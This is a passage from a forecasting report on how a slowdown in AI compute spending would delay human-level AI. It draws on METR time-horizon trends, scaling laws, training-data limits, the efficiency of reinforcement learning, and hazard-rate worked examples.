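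The flattening in the test matters more. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, R² rose to 0.972, and the forecast delay to one-week tasks from the slowdown in OpenAI's plans rose from two years to seven. On the curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so developers have to add more of the compute after growth has slowed. The evidence for the curve is weak, but the curve suggests the main forecast could be too optimistic about progress in a stall.

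The most disputed assumption is that compute limits research, so AIs doing research can't sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops applying once AIs begin improving AI in a self-sustaining loop. Lifland and colleagues think that is close, and now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Before METR reported on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. If they are right, a stall that begins after the loop does would add little delay.

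METR's findings at Anthropic also count against the idea that progress is proportional to compute growth, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express). However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That would leave the link between inputs and progress largely intact.

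### Updating the starting point

Time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than the seven-month doubling trend implied. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March she already thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That spring, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Time horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024.

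On that newer trend, AI would complete one-month tasks (167 hours) with 50% success by mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's old spending plans begins. The 2033 forecast is therefore out of date, but its method still works with new numbers.

If compute growth falls from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, the growth of time horizons is multiplied by

ln 1.4 / ln 3.55 ≈ 0.336 / 1.267 ≈ 0.27

so the doubling time rises from four months to about 15. A person who works full time does about 2,000 hours of work in a year, 125 times as much as 16 hours. Getting there takes about seven doublings, which is a little over two years at the boom's pace and nearly nine years in a stall.

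The table shows how this changes with other assumptions. In every row, the stall begins in spring 2026 and the goal is one-year tasks.

| Assumption | Doubling time in the boom | Doubling time in the stall | Years to the goal in the boom | Years to the goal in the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4 months | 15 months | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Time horizons return to the older trend | 7 months | 26 months | 4.1 | 15.3 |
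| Chips improve only 1.2 times a year in the stall | 4 months | 28 months | 2.3 | 16.1 |
| The goal is 80% success, starting from 3 hours | 4 months | 15 months | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| Better methods slow gradually, not at once | 4 months | lengthens toward 15 months | 2.3 | 5.8 |

The last row includes the gradual slowdown in methods that Whitfill and colleagues left out. It assumes that methods improved as fast as compute before the stall and that λ and β are both 0.5. This would cut almost three years from the 8.7, because researchers would still be making discoveries quickly in the first years of the stall.

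The second row matters because nobody is sure why time horizons sped up. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. With a γ of 0.45, that growth would double time horizons about every seven months, close to the old trend. Doubling them every four months would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the doubling time would be about five months, which would explain most of the speedup.

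Another explanation is that developers got a one-time gain by moving so much compute into reinforcement learning. If so, time horizons would eventually return to the slower trend even without a stall. If a stall came at that point, time horizons would take about 15 years to grow from 16 hours to one year. If the speed-up instead came from AI helping with research, the gains might continue during a stall, which would make the main estimate too pessimistic.

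### How uncertain the measurements are

The 16-hour starting point is very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tasks were by then too easy to distinguish well between the best models. METR (2026) had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

An error in the starting point shifts the predicted date more in a stall than in a boom. Going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes about 15 months at the boom's pace, but more than four and a half years if each doubling takes 15 months. So a forecaster who knew the exact pace of progress in a stall could still miss the date by several years by misjudging what today's models can do.

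Other ways of measuring the time horizon give different lengths but similar growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning tasks, but put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. A language model predicted the human times used in that analysis, so its estimates aren't necessarily better than METR's. ErnestScribbler found that METR's figures rise by 28–47% if the calculation includes people's failed attempts, since a task that someone couldn't finish was probably longer than the successful attempts suggest.

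METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. This is one of the few problems that could change the doubling time as well as the time horizons, but ErnestScribbler could not test it without more data from METR.

Some of the apparent acceleration between 2023 and early 2025 may be an illusion. The best models were then progressing from two-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, and Fithian found that longer tasks within this range are hardly more difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

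OpenAI's records of real research give some support to the four-month doubling time. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In both months, success was about ten percentage points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, so a gain of 22 or 23 points roughly equals two doublings of task length in seven months.

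Naam looked at the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time and found much slower growth between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Both results could be right if agents improved faster at tasks they sometimes finish than at ones they finish reliably. A company that wants to replace staff would care more about the slower trend.

### Why the date of the stall matters

A stall delays only the progress that developers haven't yet made. If reaching a goal would take another T years at the boom's pace, it takes T / 0.27 years in a stall, so

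delay = T × (1/0.27 − 1) ≈ 2.8 × T

A stall therefore adds about 2.8 years for each year of boom-time progress still needed when it begins. The next table applies this rule, again starting from a time horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 that doubles every four months until the stall.

| Goal at 50% success | Date if the boom continues | Delay if the stall began in spring 2026 | Delay if it begins in January 2027 | In January 2028 | In January 2029 |
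|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks (167 hours) | mid-2027 | 3.1 years | 1.0 year | none | none |
| One-year tasks (2,000 hours) | summer 2028 | 6.4 years | 4.3 years | 1.6 years | none |
| Ten-year tasks (20,000 hours) | autumn 2029 | 9.5 years | 7.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Hundred-year tasks (200,000 hours) | autumn 2030 | 12.5 years | 10.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

A stall in January 2027 would delay AI that can do one-year tasks by more than four years, while a stall in January 2029 would come too late to delay it. If time horizons go back to doubling every seven months, such AI would arrive in 2030 without a stall. A stall in January 2029 would then delay it by 3.6 years, and a stall in spring 2026 would delay it by 11.2 years.

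A stall delays harder goals longer because more of the work is left when growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues also found longer delays for goals that require higher reliability. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so developers have further to go to reach the same task length at 80% success. If human-level AI is much harder to build than these forecasts assume, a stall will delay it far longer than if it is almost within reach.

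The dates in the table are when compute growth slows, which could be well after investors stop increasing their spending. If earlier orders kept compute growing at the old rate for one more year, the delay to any goal still more than a year away would shrink by about 2.8 years.

A bust could add more years than the table shows, because a fourfold budget cut sets new training systems back by about another four years. Companies could avoid much of that delay by keeping the systems they already had.

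The table also covers only delays that the stall itself causes. If investors left because models had stopped improving, time horizons would already have fallen below the four-month trend, and the original dates would have been wrong even if spending had continued.

### What AI 2027 assumed about a slowdown

The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* included a slowdown if superhuman coding AI had not arrived by the end of 2028. It then halved the rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, to 2.35-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

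An online critic called this implausible because companies would run out of money sooner. The critic noted that the scenario had OpenAI spending $183 billion on research and development in 2028, more than all the venture capital invested in business software worldwide in 2024. The critic argued that if the necessary progress took until 2028 instead of 2027, investment might collapse first and push AGI back to the mid-2030s or later.

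One of the forecast's authors replied that the halved rates were quick guesses, and that changing them would have little effect on the most likely date or the median. He agreed that the forecast should allow for very late dates, and gave a 10% chance that superhuman coding AI would arrive after 2050 or never. But he doubted that a one-year difference could cause such a long delay. He expected that if AGI were close in 2027, AI companies' revenue would be rising and investors would keep funding them, even if growth slowed somewhat.

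The critic answered that investors want profit and would not keep funding a company just because it was close to AGI. The critic also thought OpenAI would never again raise as much money as it already had. OpenAI's cash reserves in 2026 show that this prediction was much too pessimistic. But investors have not yet had to decide whether to keep investing after a serious slowdown.

The critic was right that the assumed slowdown was mild. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, budgets must still rise 68% a year for compute to grow 2.35-fold annually, which would make them 13 times as large after five years. The halved rates therefore describe a slower boom, and forecasters can learn little from them about a plateau.

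But the author's view of how long the delay would last fits the calculations above better. If AGI had been due at the end of 2028, but compute growth fell to 1.4 times a year at the start of that year, AGI would arrive about 2.8 years late, in late 2031. To delay it until the mid-2030s, the stall would have to start at least two years before AGI was due, or do much more damage to chips and research.

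### Why long time horizons are not human-level AI

An AI with a 2,000-hour time horizon would complete half of a particular set of tasks that take people that long, which doesn't mean it could do everything a person does in a year. Companies also couldn't safely leave all shorter tasks to it. One of the designers of the time horizon, writing for METR, notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% time horizon, the length of task an AI completes 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

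Most of METR's tasks involve software, and AI's abilities vary widely between kinds of work. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Those measurements date from 2025, and the gap may have changed. If it were still 100-fold and both kinds of ability improved at the same pace, screen-based work would lag about two years behind software in a boom and about eight years behind in a stall. Human-level AI has to do nearly all non-physical work, so its date depends on the last important skill to develop.

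A similar gap separates benchmarks from the research that AI companies do themselves. The 33-fold difference Naam found at OpenAI and the 41-fold one at Google each amount to about five doublings, which take less than two years in the boom but more than six in a stall. Within OpenAI's research, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

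The longest time horizons are also hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work together, respond to feedback and change their plans. It isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could work unsupervised for three years or would need as much guidance as a human employee. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example of a skill that is hard to improve through reinforcement learning. If AI continued to lag at such skills, its time horizon on software tasks could reach a year while it remained well short of human level.

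But assuming a steady doubling time could also make human-level AI look too distant. The METR author sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could finish a task of any length that people can. Time horizons would then have to start growing faster than exponentially at some point, and AI might be able to do the hundred-year tasks in the table soon after the one-year tasks, even in a stall. Nobody has much data on when that would happen. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about how much easier each doubling gets can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

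## Would small improvements add up to human-level AI, or is a new idea needed?

The dates in the previous section assume that enough effective compute will eventually produce human-level AI. If today's methods lack something essential, companies could improve them for decades without reaching that level, and the date would depend on when somebody found the missing idea. Results from 2026 have weakened several arguments that language models can't lead to human-level AI, but models in ordinary use still don't learn on the job the way a new employee does.

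### The case for more of the same

When developers train a language model with more compute, its errors in predicting text shrink along a regular curve, known as a scaling law. In the small Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, ten times as much compute removed about 19% of the avoidable error. In a reply to *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay that doubts language models lead to AGI, Nesov points out that such curves have held over many orders of magnitude. He expected developers to train models by about 2031 with 100 to 400 times as much compute as the best ones in use when he wrote. The essay's author answered that models kept getting better but still had a basic weakness, which was that they failed on problems unlike those in their training, and that developers hid this by training them on more kinds of problems.

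A lower prediction error matters only if it brings new abilities. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* records a debate about this between two researchers, Tsvi and Abram. Abram noted that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and he thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi replied that it wouldn't be odd, because people had written the training text.

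Abram accepted this, but argued that developers had found two ways past that limit. They first trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better, which helps because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Then they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets a model discover solutions nobody has shown it. These changes reached the public in 2022 and 2024, so he expected others within a few years.

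Results since then mostly support Abram. He had complained that models explained advanced mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in unfamiliar ways. GPT-6 Astra has since saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, and the longest time horizons rose from under two hours for o3 to at least 16 hours about a year later. But mathematical answers are easy to check, and models still failed at METR's task of designing new evaluations, which takes more judgement.

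### What may be missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found a company called AMI. In September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks language models handle sequences of symbols well but can't learn from text how the physical world works. AMI is building "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop. They predict a simplified internal description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel.

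LeCun has also described language models as giant memory and retrieval systems that can't invent new solutions, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026. His point about the physical world has held up better, but it matters less here because this report's definition of human-level AI covers only non-physical work. Developers have also stopped relying on text prediction alone, so the systems he criticises are partly out of date.

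Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, makes a more moderate argument. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything, so he expected researchers to go back to trying new ideas, this time with big computers.

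Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies unintentionally made this problem worse by designing training exercises around the tests they wanted their models to do well on.

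He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). So another year of rising scores doesn't refute him. He would also expect the weaknesses seen in AI in 2026, such as the gap Naam found between performance on benchmarks and on companies' own work, and the poor judgement of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

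Patel (2025) makes a more specific complaint in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He says people are useful mainly because they learn from their mistakes as they practise a task. A model may pick up an editor's preferences during a long session, but it loses them when the session ends. Written notes help only a little. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

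Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel that office work could be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped completely, because companies can easily collect training data for each kind of job. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. If Bricken is right, developers could get most of the way to human-level AI by training models on one occupation after another, which would require money and patience more than new ideas.

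In another essay, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the effort companies put into teaching models individual skills, such as using Excel, suggests they weren't close to building a model that learns like a human. The training would be pointless if models could soon teach themselves on the job. This is reasonable evidence, but a company might still pay for the training because customers want the skills now, or because better coding models speed up its own research.

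Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it looked, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By early December, no such solution had clearly appeared. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that companies must still guide their models repeatedly, as they would new staff. The start-up it profiles sells a remedy, so it has reason to stress the problem. But the start-up's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks the problem comes mainly from how companies design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily from a fundamental limit of the models.

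One prototype, proposed by Google researchers, stores new information temporarily while people use it, then "sleeps" to move that information into permanent parameters. It adds new parts to the network to protect what it has already learned, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its own parameters and raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Most of its attempts produced no edit worth keeping, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. Nobody seems to have replicated the result. Each session also started from the original model, so the experiment didn't produce the accumulating gains that Patel wants.

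### How long the text will last

Text could run out before anyone settles these arguments. As a rule of thumb,

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Developers get the best model for their compute by keeping a certain ratio, r, of tokens to active parameters. The text they need is therefore

tokens ≈ √(r × training compute ÷ 6)

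DeepMind's Chinchilla study put r at about 20, and Meta later measured about 40 for a larger model with different data. Mixture-of-experts models need a higher ratio, probably because each token trains only the parts of the network that process it. *Slowdown After 2028* uses measurements of this effect to estimate how much text future models would need.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Text for 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
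|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the whole network | 40 | 160 trillion tokens | 580 trillion |
| Runs 1/8 of it | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Runs 1/32 of it | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The two columns of text correspond to the models Nesov thought developers could train in 2026 and 2028. By comparison, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens and Meta 40 trillion for models they released in 2025. Xataka cites an Epoch AI estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that developers could use it up between 2026 and 2032.

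Since developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, all 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 1,500 trillion, just enough for the most demanding model in the table. Nesov considered a more cautious case, with 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, and doubted that this would work well. Repeating good text can help more than adding worse text. In one experiment, a model trained twice on the half of a collection that most resembled Wikipedia did better than one trained once on the whole collection.

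Those experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and one of Nesov's readers suspected that repeating the data would help less with larger datasets. Even if 10,000 descriptions of churches all differ, a model may learn little more from the last thousand about how to work out what a building is for. Another reader replied that larger datasets keep helping because they contain more examples of rare things, some of which might appear only once in every hundred billion tokens.

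A stall would postpone the shortage of training text. The text a model needs grows with the square root of its compute, so it would grow only about 18% a year if budgets stayed flat, compared with 88% during the boom. If the largest models in 2028 use 500 times as much compute as GPT-4, the sparsest kind would need about 630 trillion tokens. With flat budgets, that would rise to 1,500 trillion after about five years, or longer if developers kept using most of their compute for reinforcement learning.

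Researchers might also find ways for models to learn more from the same text. Nesov notes that most published research on training efficiency assumed unlimited text, so a few years of research without that assumption could turn up a lot. In a contest called the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on about as much language as a person encounters. According to Abram, the models reached the level of GPT-2 after researchers adjusted the network and repeated the text more often. GPT-2, released in 2019, is very weak by today's standards, so this shows only that models can learn some things from far less text.

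Synthetic data, training material that AI systems produce, could add much more. A model can combine facts from different books and write down conclusions that nobody has published. If a computer can check those conclusions, developers can throw out the wrong ones. Otherwise, the next model may learn the previous one's mistakes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He argues that the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, so a model has to keep learning from the world itself.

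Video is the other large untapped source. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has seen more data than a large language model is trained on, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. By his estimate, the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes of visual data per second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. The model's 20 trillion tokens of text, at about three bytes each, come to 60 terabytes.

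This comparison probably exaggerates what video could add. Most of what a child sees each second is almost identical to what they saw the second before, and blind children also learn to talk and reason. Video is also much harder to learn from with today's methods. A model predicting text chooses among perhaps 65,000 tokens, while a video has vastly more possible next frames. AMI's approach avoids predicting every detail, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace text as the main source of general knowledge.

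### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning needs little new text, because a model can produce its own attempts at a problem. But in 2025 some researchers thought the method only made models better at finding answers they could already produce. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a study in which training on 1,000 worked solutions was enough to make ordinary models reason roughly as well as models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

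Another study gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With only a few attempts, models did better after reinforcement learning. But with enough attempts, somewhere between eight and 400 depending on the benchmark, the original model solved more problems. Longer training didn't raise the number of attempts the original model needed to overtake the trained one, and sometimes lowered it. Reinforcement learning seemed to make models more reliable without making them capable of anything new. Nesov thought this might severely limit its usefulness, though he noted that the game-playing system AlphaZero had gained new abilities through reinforcement learning.

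That argument is now mostly out of date. Reinforcement learning now takes most training compute, and models have since solved research-level mathematics problems and much longer programming tasks. If the 2025 finding still applied, the original models would have to produce those solutions occasionally by chance. The study also covered very short training runs of 150 to 450 steps. However, companies improved their original models over the same period, and they publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

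*How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, raised a different problem, which is how much compute reinforcement learning needs. Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare adding more reinforcement learning with letting a model think longer before it answers. On a set of competition maths problems, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ord estimated, more roughly, that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took 100 times as much compute for text prediction, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

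Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because it provides so little feedback. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single grade. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

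Early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's example, when reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as text training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. In October 2025, Ord thought companies might be able to afford one more jump before the cheap gains ended.

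A year later, time horizons were still doubling every four months. Ord's cost estimates could still be right, because companies also kept raising their budgets, which can sustain progress even when the method is very inefficient. In a stall, that inefficiency would slow progress. If compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years, and a million-fold increase takes 41.

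But companies are unlikely to use the same method for 41 years. Sutskever suggests giving models a "value function", a running estimate of how well they are doing, so they can learn from a bad decision without waiting for the final result. In the plateau described earlier, better methods and cheaper chips raise effective compute about 6,600-fold in ten years. If reinforcement learning benefits as much as other training, its gain would be close to the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's maths example.

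Developers can also use the results of longer thinking to train new models. If a model spends hours on a problem and a computer confirms the answer, developers can teach the next model to reach it in minutes. Companies would then pay for the long attempt once instead of every time a customer asks a similar question. Ord's estimates also come from comparing a few public models that differ in more than their amount of reinforcement learning, so the true trade-off between thinking and training could be quite different.

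### Steady progress or a long wait

If human-level AI needs only more effective compute, models will get a little more capable every year after a stall, and forecasters can estimate when it will arrive from the growth rate. If it needs a major discovery, models might become cheaper and more reliable for 20 years but remain unable to do a large part of office work. Progress would then jump when somebody found the missing idea.

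Tsvi expects that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, most of which people haven't found. Evolution found them by testing an enormous number of brains over a very long time. Abram replies that researchers can fix one weakness after another, and that AI only has to become good enough at research to help with the rest.

The number of missing ideas also affects how predictable the date is. Suppose discoveries arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If human-level AI needs 20 of them, the short and long waits largely cancel out, and a forecast of the total wait is typically off by about 22% (1/√20). If it needs only one, the typical error is as long as the expected wait. Past progress may look smooth because it came from many modest discoveries, and that smoothness is little help in predicting when a single big one will arrive.

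Cheaper compute helps whether progress comes from small improvements or a new idea. The researchers who invented the Transformer in 2017 used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment, which Sutskever thinks equals about two of today's chips. If a dollar buys 40% more computing every year, an experiment that costs $1 million in 2028 will cost about $35,000 in 2038. Even if chip research stopped growing and improvements slowed, it would cost about $77,000. Many university groups could then afford to test ideas that only a large company could try before.

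Suppose each serious attempt at a new approach has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the missing idea. This number is invented to show how the wait depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts in the first year | Growth in attempts per year | Years until an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | none | 14 |
| 25 | 10% | 20 |
| 25 | none | 55 |

The last two rows represent a bust in which researchers make only a quarter as many attempts. The wait is much shorter if falling costs let that number grow 10% a year than if it stays low. AI systems that can run small experiments on their own could increase the number further.

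The variety of attempts also matters. Sutskever complains that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. If 90 of the 100 attempts during a boom are variations on the same method, only ten explore anything new. A field with 25 attempts could match that if ten of them tried something new. Neural networks survived the AI winters partly because a few researchers kept working on them when they were unfashionable.

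A smaller field might just as easily become more cautious. Sutskever says companies like scaling because it is a low-risk investment, while nobody can promise that research will find anything. After a bust, the remaining companies might use their money to make existing products cheaper, and universities might avoid a subject that had embarrassed its supporters. Researchers would then make fewer attempts without exploring a wider range of ideas.

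They might also fail to recognise a good idea. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever replied that researchers don't need the biggest computers to show that a new approach works, and that his company's $3 billion goes further because the company doesn't have to serve customers or develop products. In a bust, researchers could run larger tests in data centres left over from the boom, if the owners were willing to rent them out cheaply.

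A late discovery could have a sudden effect. Patel expects that once AI can learn on the job, copies working in different companies will be able to combine everything they learn. If somebody discovered how to do this 20 years into a plateau, a dollar would buy about 70 to 840 times as much computing as at the plateau's start, depending on how much chip research had slowed. Companies could then run far more copies than they could have in 2028.

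## How likely is human-level AI in each decade after a stall?

A forecast of human-level AI is more useful if it gives probabilities for different dates instead of a single date, because nobody knows how much more compute human-level AI would take or whether it also needs a new idea. The hazard rate is the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. For example, if it arrives before 2030 in 20 of 100 equally likely futures and during 2030 in another eight, the chance of arrival in 2030 is 8%. The hazard rate for that year is 8/80, or 10%, because it counts only the 80 futures in which human-level AI has not arrived before 2030.

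If arrival depends on effective compute, then roughly

hazard per year = hazard per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

During the boom, training systems grow 3.55-fold a year and methods improve about threefold, so effective compute grows by about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. In a stall, the slowdown factor calculated earlier reduces this to about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. The hazard rate (the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI if it hasn't been reached already) then falls by almost three-quarters, unless the next tenfold increase in effective compute is more likely to produce it than the last one was.

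### The case for an early peak

80,000 Hours argues that AGI is more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after that, because developers are most likely to succeed while the compute and workforce behind AI research are growing fastest. The world's computing power for AI grows about threefold a year, so each year developers can run three times as many models and also make each one more capable.

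Todd, who wrote the article, expects this to continue until at least 2028. After that, ASML might be able to supply only enough lithography machines for chip production to grow 20% a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow about 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the research workforce also grew much more slowly, the same progress would take five to seven years.

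Todd expects either AGI by around 2030 or much slower progress. Very roughly, and assuming no major pause, he gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within a few years. He gives 30% to a medium scenario in which progress slows after 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the fast scenario ends with 2029, they imply that the chance of such AI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, is about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. This drop is much smaller than "by 2030 or much slower" suggests.

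Patel put the argument more strongly in 2025, writing that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030. By then, he argued, developers would be unable to keep raising training compute, and researchers would be running out of easy discoveries. He called AGI timelines "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the probability is concentrated in early dates, with a long tail of later ones.

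However, a lognormal curve doesn't have to fall steeply. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. If the waiting time from mid-2025 has a median of seven years, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides it by 2.7, the hazard rate peaks at about 12% a year in late 2029, when Patel expected it to peak. It is still 9% at the end of 2039 and 7% at the end of 2049, so a collapse in the rate would require a sudden break in the curve.

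Nesov's estimates show no decline in the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. In 2025 he expected compute to grow about 100-fold more before the slowdown around 2030, and gave a 30% chance that this would be enough for AGI. He gave another 50% to the years from 2030 to 2045, in which he expected a further 1,000-fold growth, and 20% to later dates. The chance per calendar year falls by almost half after 2030, but the hazard rate stays at 7–8% because there are fewer futures left in which AGI has not yet arrived.

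Nesov's hazard rate stayed level while compute grew more slowly, so each tenfold increase in compute had to become more likely to produce AGI. His numbers imply a 16% chance per tenfold increase before 2030 and 34% after. He reasoned that developers would have more time for tedious engineering work, which extra compute can't replace. He also expected the chances to be highest early in the 2030s, because if AGI still didn't work after a few years of that effort, developers would probably need more compute than they had.

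Patel and Nesov therefore agree about the compute slowdown but disagree about how much calendar time helps. A stall lowers the hazard rate only a little if researchers mostly need time to use what they already have, but a lot if they mostly need larger models and more experiments. The example below uses the second assumption, so it leans pessimistic.

### A worked example

Suppose the boom continues until the end of 2029, with effective compute growing by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year for three years, then by 0.27 a year. Suppose also that the increase still needed for human-level AI at the end of 2026 is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 12 orders of magnitude. No experiment supports this range.

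Before the stall, developers cover 3.09 of the 12 orders, so the chance that human-level AI arrives by then is 3.09/12, or 26%. If it doesn't arrive, 8.91 orders of the range remain. Developers cover half of that in

4.455 / 0.27 ≈ 16.5 years

which puts the median date in mid-2046.

The table repeats the calculation for narrower and wider ranges. The last row has no upper limit and uses the same hazard for every order of magnitude, set so that the chance of success before the stall is again 26%. The chances for each period assume that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2029. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

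| Orders of magnitude still needed | Chance before the stall | Median date after the stall | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | 2060–2099 | 2100 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 52% | 2035 | 93% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 to 12 | 26% | 2046 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 0 to 20 | 15% | 2061 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 52% | 0% |
| No upper limit | 26% | 2056 | 23% | 18% | 14% | 30% | 16% |

With a range of 12, the hazard rate is about 10% in 2029 and drops to 3% in 2030. It then climbs to almost 8% by 2050, but only because the range has an upper limit and each year without success uses up more of it. Success becomes certain in the early 2060s, which nobody has grounds to assume. With no upper limit, the hazard rate stays at 2.6% a year after the stall, and there is a 16% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive this century.

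The choice of range shifts the median by 26 years, far more than most assumptions about the stall do. If methods slow down gradually, as in the earlier calculation for a plateau, effective compute grows by 3.8 orders of magnitude in the first ten years instead of 2.7. For the range of 12, the median then comes earlier, around the end of 2041. If research on chips also stops growing, the median is late 2045. A bust that left developers with training systems a quarter as large would delay the 2041 date by about two years, since better methods would make up part of the loss.

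The example also assumes that today's methods would certainly reach human level with enough compute. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that they couldn't at any scale. After three more years of fast growth without success, that chance rises to 25%, and the median date moves from 2046 to about 2052, unless somebody finds the missing idea first.

### Delay and evidence

After a stall, forecasters have to adjust their dates for the delay, whatever its cause, and again for what the cause shows about how hard human-level AI is to achieve.

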